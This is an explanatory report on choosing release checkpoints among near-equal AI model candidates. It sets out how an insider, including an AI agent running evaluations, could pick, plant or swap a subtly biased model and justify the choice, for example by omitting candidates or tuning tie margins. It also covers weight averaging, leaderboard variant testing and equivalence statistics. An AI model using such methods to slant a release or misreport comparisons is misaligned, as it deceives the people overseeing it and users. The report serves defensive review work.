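# Choosing a release checkpoint among near-equal candidates, and how the choice can hide a biased model

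## Why the choice of a release checkpoint can hide a bias

Before releasing an AI model, a developer has to choose among many versions of it. These are usually checkpoints, copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at intervals during training. Late checkpoints often score about the same on the developer's tests but can still behave differently in situations the tests don't cover. The choice therefore rests partly on judgement, so someone who wanted a particular kind of model released could pick the checkpoint that suited them and defend it as a judgement call.

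Shi and Chen (2026), in *Paritok-4B*, give an unusually frank account of an innocent choice of checkpoint. Their small model shortens the files and logs that a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software) sends to a larger model at every turn. Training ran for 2,538 steps and saved a checkpoint every 200. Shi and Chen compared the last five on 100 held-out pieces of text. The five differed by at most 3 points in how often they agreed with a reference model about which pieces to discard, and by at most 4.7 points in textual overlap with that model's output. Shi and Chen released step 2,000, although step 2,200 scored marginally best on the aggregate metrics. Step 2,200 compressed text to 22.1% of its length, against 23.6% for step 2,000, and agreed with the reference model on one more of the 100 pieces.

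Shi and Chen gave two reasons for choosing step 2,000. It was the only checkpoint that passed all four of their tests on real traffic. It also showed no structural oddity, whereas the final checkpoint compressed the most protected category of text harder than the next category down, which reverses the intended order. Neither reason helps an outsider much. The reversal was in the final checkpoint, so it is no reason to reject step 2,200. It is only a weak reason to reject the final checkpoint, because Shi and Chen's own audit found the same slight reversal in the training data, where the median output kept 37.9% of a protected text and 40.8% of a text in the next category. Their account of the choice does not report how step 2,200 did on each of the four tests. They concede that the selection is "not fully determined by the numbers we can publish" and that anyone who repeats the comparison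 will arrive at step 2,200.

Nothing here suggests bad faith, and a team with something to hide would be unlikely to disclose all this. But an engineer who had pushed for step 2,000 because it happened to favour some supplier's software could give the same explanation, that the scores were nearly equal and step 2,000 did better on in-house tests, and a reader with only the paper could not tell the two cases apart.

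### How one project ends with many models

A large language model is first pretrained to predict text from an enormous corpus. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A team can branch at any stage. It may repeat post-training with a different data mixture, reward setting or random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data), and it saves checkpoints along each branch. It can also average the weights of several checkpoints to make another model. Training with three seeds on each of two data mixtures, and saving ten checkpoints per run, already produces sixty models. They all belong to the candidate pool, which is every version the team could have released, including those it dropped early.

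Gates eliminate most of the candidates. A gate is a test that a candidate must pass before release, such as a minimum score on coding problems or a limit on how often the model helps with dangerous requests. The candidates that pass every gate and whose scores differ by less than a stated margin form the tied set.

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026), a study of image models, found more than one eligible checkpoint in 391 of 540 training runs at an accuracy margin of 0.5. Choosing among the eligible checkpoints by how reliable their confidence estimates were led to a different choice from the most accurate checkpoint in 264 of those 391 runs, or about two-thirds. So once a team allows a margin, its second criterion often decides which checkpoint it releases. Reliability is a legitimate criterion, but one that the team would not admit to using could change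 the choice in the same way.

A trait is a measurable behaviour that the gates don't cover, such as how often a model recommends one company's products. A quirk is a trait that the developer did not intend and that one candidate shows more than its siblings do. Quirks can matter a great deal to users. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered people, although it had looked fine on the company's routine evaluations.

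Writing a selection rule in advance doesn't always remove discretion, even when people are plainly trying to remove it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil-language model, fixed its rule before the pilot runs. To be eligible, a checkpoint had to stay within 1.0 point of an earlier reference checkpoint on a translation measure, pass probes about its own identity and about crises, and use tools no worse than the reference. Among the eligible checkpoints, the rule would take the earliest one within 2 points of the best chat score, but no checkpoint was eligible.

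The checkpoints from steps 700 to 1,029 all failed a single item by accepting a user's false claim that they had earlier called themselves Gemma (a Google model). The developers waived the item, the rule then pointed to step 700, and the first author made the final release choice. They list both the waiver and the release choice among five departures from their written plans. The release choice is listed because step 700 had met the final test against only one of its two opponents. Disclosing these departures is good practice, and the waiver seems reasonable. Still, a person had to decide which failure to waive, and readers would not have known this without the disclosure.

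### Picking, planting and swapping

Here, an insider is a person or an AI agent with legitimate access to training or release decisions who uses that access for an undeclared purpose. It helps to distinguish three things an insider might do.

The insider can *pick* from a tied set of candidates that honest training has produced, by privately finding out which one has a quirk useful to them and then arguing for it on other grounds. Every gate result is genuine. Training a few more honest variants, in the hope that one leans further the way the insider wants, is still picking, but the larger pool improves the odds. Picking is the central case for anyone who has to defend or review a release.

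The insider can *plant* a doctored variant in the pool by fine-tuning a model on slanted data or editing its weights. If the variant clears the gates and scores within the margin, the release meeting looks the same as it does with picking. Chance no longer limits the strength of the trait, but planting leaves something to find, such as a data file, a code change or an unexplained difference in the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft researchers implanted a hidden trigger by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons, and they advise comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model. The article also says that Microsoft has seen no attacker use the method.

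The insider can also *swap* the weights after everyone has approved a different model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, worry about this and recommend checksums (short file fingerprints that change if the file does) and signed checkpoints. Swapping is a problem of file security, so a better way of choosing the checkpoint would not prevent it.

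The closest academic treatment of picking concerns much simpler models. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, worked with models that predict things like loan repayment from tables of data. They define the near-equal models as every model f with

L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × L₀

where L is the error on held-out data, L₀ is the error of the best model and ε is the tolerance. With a best error of 0.200 and a tolerance of 1%, anything up to 0.202 counts as equal. "Soft manipulation" means running many plausible training procedures and reporting whichever near-equal model gives the output one wants, which is picking. "Hard manipulation" means editing the parameters of a finished model, which is one way of planting.

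On four standard datasets, hard edits could reverse the decision for any individual, with a single exception, while keeping the error within 1% of the original. Soft search had smaller effects but still reversed a large share of decisions. Both methods could fully reverse an estimate of how much climate change affects extreme wildfires in California.

Chou and colleagues argue that an auditor could not detect hard edits by reviewing the documentation or querying the model, however many queries they made, but could detect them from the training data and code. Soft manipulation would pass even that check, because the chosen model really does come from the disclosed code and data. Only pre-registration, in which developers commit in advance to a plan for which models to train and how to search among them, would expose it. Chou and colleagues did not test these claims experimentally, and they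 assume that developers don't lie outright in their disclosures. It is an open question how far the measured effects carry over to language models. Language models cost far more to train, so an insider has fewer of them to search through, but each one also has far more behaviour that no gate covers.

The idea appears in earlier work. *X Hacking* (2024) describes automated searches that keep only models that match a baseline's performance and also give the explanation the analyst wanted, so a person or program can "cherry-pick" among them. A survey, *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), collects studies in which equally accurate models satisfied a fairness or explanation measure while defeating its purpose. It adds that this can happen unintentionally, when a team overfits to one metric. This makes intent harder for an investigator to establish, since a model that looks hand-picked may come from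 a team that was only optimizing a metric.

### Who has described the threat, and what has happened so far

Concern about release decisions in particular comes from work on secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions of a model to advance a particular person's or group's interests. In 2025, Dave Banerjee asked how someone who had trained such a model could get an AI company to adopt it as its main internal model. The routes he considered included tampering with the stored weights and persuading the relevant people to promote the compromised model. He thought all the routes were difficult and likely to be discovered, and his best guess was that persuasion was the easiest. Persuasion would still be hard, because colleagues will want a new model that beats the current one in almost every respect, so the attacker has to deliver a real advance in capability along with the hidden loyalty.

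A tie removes most of that difficulty. If the team already accepts that several candidates are equally good, nobody has to be convinced that one is better, and a mild preference from a trusted engineer may settle the choice. Banerjee was writing about planted loyalties, not ties, so this is an inference from his argument.

Choosing among checkpoints is a seriously limited way to bias a model, because it can only use what honest training happens to produce. A run is very unlikely to produce, by accident, a model that schemes for one named executive. Someone choosing a checkpoint could more realistically get a model that is slightly more favourable to one company or political position than the other candidates are. Banerjee and Aarne consider steady ideological bias the least concerning way to subvert a model, because evaluators can uncover it by prompting the model repeatedly on sensitive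 topics. That is fair for politics, where evaluators already know what to ask, but less reassuring for a preference about cloud providers or accounting software, which someone would first have to think of testing. Finding a bias also doesn't show whether anyone wanted it.

Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states (which they consider the most likely), insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as possible attackers. Banerjee co-wrote that report, so it is not a second, independent source. It rates insiders as moderately likely to attack a model and singles out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior researchers, who are also close to release decisions, have less authority but more direct contact with the training pipeline.

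The AI agents on the list are systems whose goals have drifted from what their developers intended. Banerjee and Aarne think current agents probably can't tamper with a successor's training but may soon be able to. Picking a checkpoint takes much less ability. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raised the possibility that an agent inside a laboratory could fudge numbers or bury inconvenient results. Anthropic says its model Claude now writes over 80% of the company's internal code. An agent that runs the evaluations and drafts the comparison of candidates would only have to leave out one candidate to influence the choice. It might not even need a hidden goal, since Chou and colleagues count a coding agent with simple instructions to compare models and optimise a metric among the motivated parties.

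A biased release does not by itself show that someone tampered with the model, because models also pick up odd attachments by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* discusses this problem for loyalties in general (a schemer is a model that conceals its aims). Deliberate tampering has to pass through the training pipeline, where it tends to leave traces in logs, data and commit histories, and penalties can deter an attacker with a career to lose. According to the essay, a loyalty to some employee that resembled an ordinary quirk would justify a closer look at the model but not at the employee. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, this "provides some cover for intentional ones".

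A bias is easier to pass off as an accident when someone picks a checkpoint that already has it than when someone tampers with the weights. The bias did arise by accident, and the weights are exactly what training produced. Only the choice was deliberate, and whoever made it can give a reason, which may be a perfectly good one.

As of November 2026, there is no publicly documented case of anyone choosing a release checkpoint for a malicious purpose. The nearest recent event is an insider case unrelated to model selection. According to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge, not yet tested in court, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer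 data.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence about whether insiders have deliberately chosen biased checkpoints. Such a choice would leave behind a model that passes its release tests and a memo that gives sensible reasons for picking it, and few people investigate those. But the insider would first have to find the bias by running tests that nobody asked for on many candidates, and those runs may be the only trace of what the insider did.

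## Listing every candidate version

A reviewer can judge a choice only against the alternatives, and a project usually has far more of them than the few shortlisted for the release meeting. Some cost almost nothing to make and others cost millions of dollars, which affects who could have made one quietly.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to price them roughly. Olmo 3 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and the larger version has 32 billion weights. Producing the first reasoning model of that size took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at the paper's price of $2 per chip-hour. The table applies the same price to separate stages. The last column is a judgement about how laboratories usually divide the work and doesn't come from the paper.

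| One more candidate | Extra training | Rough cost | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another saved step of a run already under way | None | Storage only | Whoever sets the saving interval |
| An average of two saved checkpoints | None | Storage only | Anyone who can read both files |
| Another preference-tuning run (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 64 chips, 18 hours | $2,300 | An engineer with a small share of the cluster |
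| Another fine-tuning run on example conversations | 256 chips, 36 hours | $18,000 | A post-training engineer |
| Another mid-training run (a short late stage of pretraining on selected data) | 512 chips, under 36 hours | Under $37,000 | The pretraining team |
| Another reinforcement learning run | 224 chips, 5 days | $54,000 | The reinforcement learning team |
| Another main pretraining run | 512 chips for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 | $1.95 million | Only a team with leadership's approval |

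A commercial frontier model costs far more, but its candidates probably rank in a similar order by cost. These prices exclude testing. Evaluation took 10 to 20% of Ettinger and colleagues' computing budget while they developed their post-training recipe on the smaller model. Testing a saved step or an average costs more than making it.

### Saved steps, reruns and new data

The people running a training run choose both how often it produces a candidate and when it stops. The Olmo team released a reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as version 3.1. Between the two releases, the score on a hard test of instruction-following rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while the score on a chat benchmark fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The team stopped at 2,300 steps because it lacked the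 computing power to continue, although performance had not fully levelled off. The two released models are far from tied, but many neighbouring steps in the run presumably performed about equally well.

Repeating post-training with a new random seed takes more compute than saving another checkpoint, but an engineer needs very little justification for it. The data, settings and code stay the same, so a reviewer who reads the recipe will see nothing unusual. Sometimes a run branches without anyone planning it. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), a guide to training translation systems, describes "forking" a run. In the software it covers, a restarted run began at a random position in the training data, so restarting twice from one checkpoint gave two models with different final weights.

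Recording the seed may not be enough to recreate a candidate. In the Olmo team's reinforcement learning, some machines generate answers while others update the weights, and neither group waits for the other, so timing partly determines which answers go into each update. Repeating such a run with the same seed will therefore probably produce a slightly different model. The only reliable way to preserve a candidate is to keep its weights.

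A second main pretraining run would take about 70% of the Olmo budget, and dozens of people would know about it, so an insider is unlikely to commission one. However, a large laboratory may have an older or abandoned pretrained model that someone could revive. Branching at mid-training is cheaper. The Olmo team ran that stage twice for its larger model, with different seeds.

Changing the data is the least random way to get a new candidate. The Olmo team tried five mixtures for mid-training. One heavy in general knowledge scored 27.5 on mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the mixture the team used and 60.8 for one heavy in mathematics and code. For preference tuning, the team made nine mixtures by hand, guided by its experts' intuition and some earlier experiments, and kept the one that tested best.

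Anyone who can edit a mixture or a filter can also change traits that no benchmark covers. The Olmo team's filters removed training examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". That decision is defensible, but it probably also changes how the model talks about politics. Reward weights, which set how much each goal counts in reinforcement learning, can have similar effects. When the team rewarded only precise instruction-following, higher scores on that skill came with lower chat scores. A candidate from a changed mixture is harder to classify than one from a changed seed. If somebody slanted the data on purpose, the candidate is a planted variant, even though the change may look like another experiment.

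### Averaging turns a list into a range

Weight averaging, also called merging or souping, averages each weight's values across several checkpoints. It generally works only when the checkpoints descend from the same pretrained model, because models that start from different random weights tend to store what they learn in different places.

The simplest method gives the last m checkpoints equal shares:

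θ̄ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₘ) / m

Here θ is all the weights of one checkpoint. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) examines this method as a way to smooth out scores that fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints, with m from 2 to 20.

An exponential moving average keeps a running average E and updates it each time training produces new weights:

Eₜ = β × Eₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ

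The decay constant β lies between 0 and 1. Weights that are k updates old make up a (1 − β) × βᵏ share of the average, so recent weights count for more, and a larger β spreads the average over more updates. With β = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates.

Suppose one weight has the values 1.00, 1.20, 0.80 and 1.40 at four successive checkpoints. Releasing the last checkpoint gives 1.40, and averaging all four equally gives 1.10. An EMA with β = 0.5 that starts from the first value is 1.10 after the second checkpoint, 0.95 after the third and 1.175 after the fourth. With β = 0.9, the final value is about 1.04, because the first value still has a coefficient of about 0.73. The same four checkpoints therefore give at least four different models, depending on the chosen method and constant.

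Interpolation mixes two models A and B:

θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ_A + α × θ_B

At α = 0 the result is A, at α = 1 it is B, and every value in between gives another model, so a pool that allows averaging has no fixed size. The sixty models in the last section's example form 1,770 pairs, and mixing each pair at nine settings from 0.1 to 0.9 gives 15,930 more candidates without any further training. Neighbouring mixtures will mostly behave alike, so these aren't 15,930 independent models, but someone can still adjust α until a trait looks right. α can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A value above 1 exaggerates whatever distinguishes B from A, although quality will suffer if α goes too far.

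Small changes in α can affect even the scores. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) includes a decision log from a project on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A merge of two trained models with shares of 0.25 and 0.75 solved 12 of 50 validation tasks. A merge with shares of 0.30 and 0.70 solved only 5, and an equal average of three checkpoints solved 10. The project kept the first merge.

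With only 50 tasks, much of the gap between 12 and 5 could be luck (it is just under two standard errors), so these results don't show that 0.25 is a sharp optimum. If scores vary this much between neighbouring mixtures, an insider who wants a particular one can try several and will often find that it also has a respectable score. Giving every tied candidate an equal share would remove some of this freedom, provided that nobody adjusts the ingredients afterwards.

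### What developers say they do

Averaging checkpoints has been common practice for years. The guide from 2018 reports that averaging recent checkpoints of a translation model reduced the fluctuation between them and usually raised quality slightly. In *LiLiuM* (2024), eBay's developers compared averaging with choosing the last checkpoint, the one that best predicted held-out text, or the one that did best on practical tasks. The checkpoint that did best in English did poorly in most other languages, and on average it scored slightly below the last one. They chose to average over roughly the last 20,000 training iterations because that window worked best for them.

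The Olmo team combined averaging with selection at nearly every stage. For the 32-billion-weight model, it merged the two mid-training runs, which had scored 66.8 and 65.4 on mathematics. The merged model scored 69.7, so the team adopted it. Initial experiments on the smaller model showed no similar gain, so the team kept a single run there. In the previous generation of the 32-billion-weight model, the merge of four runs had the best mathematics score, but one of the four scored higher on a broad test of knowledge, with 75.5 against 75.0. After extending the new model to handle longer documents, the team averaged the last three checkpoints of that run, from steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921.

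*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), on a later model from the same project, describes a similar merge of two mid-training runs on separate portions of data. The developers also trained two versions of the long-document stage that differed in how the model keeps track of word positions. They released the version that scored 85.0 on the longest documents, while the other scored 76.9. An outsider can easily follow this choice because the gap is large and the criterion is clear.

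The Olmo team relied more on judgement in post-training. For the reasoning model, it fine-tuned with four learning rates (the size of each training update), picked the best candidates by benchmark, and then read each one's answers to a set of questions, which it calls a "vibe test". The resulting model was a weighted merge of two checkpoints with different learning rates. For the version that answers without long reasoning, the team took two preference-tuned models into reinforcement learning, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better on the vibe test.

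The team then ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score. In a tie, it gave more weight to benchmarks that don't reward longer answers, because it didn't want a long-winded model. It finished with another vibe test to catch bad behaviour that the benchmarks might miss. The rule is unusually clear, and the reasons are sensible. Scores differed little between versions trained with answer limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens (word fragments), but in an internal demonstration, people who tried the models noticed undesirable behaviour in one of the two versions at each model size. A reviewer would want to know which questions they asked and what they disliked.

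Some teams also keep certain tests out of selection, so that choosing the best version doesn't inflate the score they publish. The Olmo team used one set of long-document tests to guide development and kept another for the final checkpoints. For the previous generation, the developers reserved 1,119 problems from a well-known mathematics test for reporting final results (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

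### Why the number of candidates matters

The best-documented dispute about undisclosed candidates concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical method called Bradley-Terry to turn the votes into a score for each model. On this kind of scale, a model that leads another by 100 points would win about 64% of the votes between them.

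In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled data on 2 million Chatbot Arena contests covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find models that companies were testing anonymously, they crawled about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and collected the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including its variants on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Some attributions may be wrong because models sometimes misstate who made them, but Singh and colleagues think their count is too low because it misses the specialised leaderboards for tasks such as coding.

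Testing many versions and publishing only the best score gives a biased result, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than a typical one. Singh and colleagues simulated this with a family of variants whose average true score was 1,200, and tracked the highest score as the number of variants rose to 50. They report the size of the effect inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary of findings and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text.

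They also ran a small real experiment. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them on the leaderboard. Two different final candidates for a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the organisation behind the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gain depends entirely on how widely the variants' scores vary, a figure Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores didn't really differ. LMArena also denied favouring any provider, since its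 published policy let all of them test as many variants as capacity allowed. It did not contest the count of 27.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Most of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product.

LMArena is right about the simulation, and its point about the identical copies is fair. The margins of error for the two different candidates also overlap, so that result is only suggestive. But the objection covers only luck in the voting, which fresh votes remove, and not real differences between variants. LMArena accepts that real differences can raise a score, and counts this as a benefit because the site helps companies find their best model. An insider who searches 27 variants for the one that most favours a supplier's products may also find a real difference, a preference that won't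 fade after release. Someone who sees only the released model can't tell whether it was chosen from 27 versions or was the only one made.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed with the Arena's first public reply. The Arena had said that it published a score only for the model a company released, and he thought this skipped over the researchers' point. Since September 2025, LMArena's policy has been to mark the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It still allows multiple variants and sends the results for unreleased ones to the provider privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to go further by publishing every score and setting a public limit on variants, for example three at a time.

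The Llama 4 release also showed that knowing the number of candidates isn't enough. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick model ranked second on that tool in April 2025, which puzzled users who tried it and didn't find it that good. One explanation is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one it released. A test result is evidence about a release only if the team can show that the tested and released files are the same.

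### What a complete list contains

For each candidate, the list needs:

- a checksum of the weights, and the checkpoint or checkpoints it came from
- what changed from its parent, such as the training step, seed, data mixture, reward weights or learning rate
- for an average, the ingredients, the method and the shares or decay constant, plus any other shares that somebody tried
- who started the run and when, including the name of the AI agent if an agent started it
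- every test that anyone ran on it, including informal ones and tests on outside sites, with the results
- whether it is still in the running and, if not, who dropped it and why.

The list has to cover crashed runs, runs stopped early and older base models the team considered, because unwanted candidates are easiest to leave out in those cases. If other models were later built from a variant, as happened with both of the Olmo team's preference-tuned models, those belong on the list too.

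Averaged checkpoints need separate treatment because nobody can list every possible mixture. The team can decide before testing starts which checkpoints may be averaged and in what proportions, and log every mixture that anyone tests. An engineer could still merge two checkpoints on a private machine, try a few hundred questions and delete the file without listing it. The log of who copied the two checkpoints might be the only trace.

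## Deciding which candidates score the same

Two checkpoints rarely get identical scores, so a team has to work out which of its candidates to treat as tied. The team can use statistics to estimate how much of a gap could be due to chance, but it also has to decide how large a gap it cares about.

### The error on a score

A benchmark is a sample of the questions a team could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of that change. For a test of n questions, each marked right or wrong, and a model that answers a share p of them correctly,

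SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A model that gets 80% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 77.5% to 82.5%.

A comparison of two models must account for the error in both scores. If the team knows only the overall scores, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which comes to 1.8 points for two models at about 80%. The gap then has to be about 3.5 points to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

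*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the models question by question instead. Each question counts as +1 if only model A gets it right, −1 if only model B does, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the difference is √(v / n), where v is the variance of those values. For two models with similar scores, v is almost the same as the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. If that share is 10% on a 1,000-question benchmark, the standard error is √(0.1 / 1,000) = 0.01, or 1 point, and a gap of about 2 points is enough to tell the models apart. A would then have to get at least 60 of those 100 questions right.

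This paired comparison needs no extra test runs, because all the candidates are normally given the same test. The team only has to save the result for each question as well as the total.

The 10% figure is an assumption, and many pairs of models disagree more often. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that the paired error is usually about the same as the error on one model's score. In the example, the paired error would then be 1.3 points, and the smallest gap the test could detect would be about 2.5 points. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run probably agree more often than Wang's typical pair.

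A team can also miss a real gap. With a paired error of 1 point, it would miss a true difference of 2 points about half the time. To catch a true difference 80% of the time, the test needs about 870 questions if the difference is 3 points and about 7,800 if it is 1 point. Miller, using slightly different assumptions, gets 969 questions for a 3-point difference and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

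Several things can make the error larger or smaller than these formulas suggest:

- **Random answers.** A language model usually gives different answers when asked the same question again. Averaging several answers to each question removes much of this noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 problems, Wang estimates that a paired comparison needs a gap of about 8 points for a typical pair, and only 2 to 4 points with averaging.
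- **Related questions.** Ten questions about one passage are not ten independent pieces of evidence. When Miller allowed for this on a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.
- **The grader.** If another AI model marks the answers, its mistakes add error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares two independent samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. A release team could do this with one checkpoint before comparing any others.

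### Showing that two candidates are tied

A test that finds no statistically significant difference between two checkpoints doesn't show that they are tied, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. Treating such a result as a tie is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026).

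An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the difference between candidates is small. The team chooses a margin, δ, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ, the team can treat the candidates as equivalent within that margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

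The table shows what happens when A beats B by 1 point, the models disagree on 10% of questions, and the margin is 2 points.

| Questions | 90% interval for A's lead | Shown to differ? | Shown to be equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.2 to +6.2 | No | No |
| 1,000 | −0.6 to +2.6 | No | No |
| 10,000 | +0.5 to +1.5 | Yes | Yes |

With 10,000 questions, A is almost certainly better than B, but by too little to matter. With 100 questions, the team has learned very little, but under the rule "no significant difference means a tie", any two candidates within about 6 points of each other would count as tied. An insider who wanted more candidates to choose from could get them by arguing for a smaller test. An equivalence rule removes that incentive, because a small test can't establish a tie.

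Showing that two candidates are equivalent takes more data than people might expect. If they are equally accurate and disagree on 10% of questions, a team needs about 2,100 questions for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 percentage points of each other, and about 8,600 to show that they are within 1 point. With 1,000 questions, the team can realistically show that they are within 3 points.

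These figures apply to two finished models. A claim that one training method is as good as another also has to allow for differences between runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, examined an earlier study by Knopov that trained an image model twice with each of two methods. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.006 of each other, but the study couldn't show equivalence within 0.01. They estimate that it had only about a 3% chance of doing so and would have needed about 12 runs per method. A team that trains once on each data mixture similarly has too few runs to conclude that the new mixture made no difference.

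### Choosing the margin

Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change the practical decision, which statistics can't supply. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, also bases it on the smallest effect of interest. In an example from *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients with back pain say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, when their score changes by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. A release team could similarly ask how large a difference in coding test scores its users would notice, though few developers are likely to have measured this.

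The margin determines how many candidates count as tied. Suppose five candidates pass every gate and score 80.6, 80.3, 79.9, 79.2 and 78.5, and the team treats all those within the margin of the top score as tied. A margin of 0.5 points gives two candidates, 1 point gives three, 1.5 points gives four and 2.5 points gives all five. Someone who favours the fourth candidate can get it into the tied set without claiming that it is the best, by making what sounds like a technical argument that 1.5 points is a more sensible margin than 1.

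The team should fix the margin for treating candidates as equivalent before anyone sees the scores, because the margin can change the conclusion. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for a small language model on judging whether film reviews are positive, using 25 matched pairs of runs. The average difference was 0.84 points, with a 90% interval from 0.67 to 1.01. The two learning rates are equivalent within 2 points but not within 1 point, because the interval extends past 1.

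If the margin is much smaller than the error, which candidates count as tied is largely a matter of luck. The highest score in a large pool is usually a lucky one, so equally good candidates can fall outside a narrow margin below it. With twenty equally good candidates and a paired error of 1 point, only about a third would typically score within 1 point of the leader. A narrower margin therefore gives an insider fewer candidates to choose from, but it also excludes good models at random.

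### What choosing the best-scoring checkpoint gains

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on whether teams can find a better checkpoint. Its main collection has 75 completed fine-tuning runs across 24 configurations of model, task and training settings. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints to choose from, for a total of 1,038. The median gap between the best and worst checkpoint in a run was 3.5 points, so choosing well seemed to offer some gain.

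Chang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint using held-out validation examples:

- **Generated accuracy** picks the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly.
- **Agreement** collects the most common answer to each question across all the run's checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that gives that answer most often. It doesn't need to know the correct answers.
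- **Validation loss** picks the checkpoint that gives the highest probability to the words of the reference answers.

They then scored every choice on separate test questions and compared it with keeping the last checkpoint. For 60 of the runs, all on mathematics, they also varied the number of validation examples from 32 to the full set of about 310. They repeated this with 200 random orderings of the examples, keeping the checkpoints and test questions the same. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

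| Rule | Gain from 32 to about 310 examples | Gain over validation loss, full set | Gain over the last checkpoint, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | +0.32 (+0.10 to +0.56) | +0.71 (+0.25 to +1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) |
| Agreement | +0.29 (+0.11 to +0.50) | +0.85 (+0.36 to +1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) |
| Validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to +0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

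Validation loss did worse than simply taking the last checkpoint, so a team that compared the first two rules only with validation loss could honestly report that testing the model's answers had found a better checkpoint. Compared with the last checkpoint, generated accuracy gained a hundredth of a point on average. Extra validation data helped mainly by making the rule less harmful. With 32 examples, its choice scored an estimated 0.31 points below the last checkpoint, and with the full set it matched it.

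Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, and fixed the analysis plan before training. Increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to 1,024 improved the checkpoints chosen by generated accuracy by 0.87 points. The gain over the last checkpoint was 0.09 points (−0.06 to +0.22). In a test on school mathematics problems, with 1,024 new validation questions, the gain over the last checkpoint was 0.35 points (−0.36 to +1.34).

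The best checkpoint can look much better than it is when it is chosen and scored on the same questions. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

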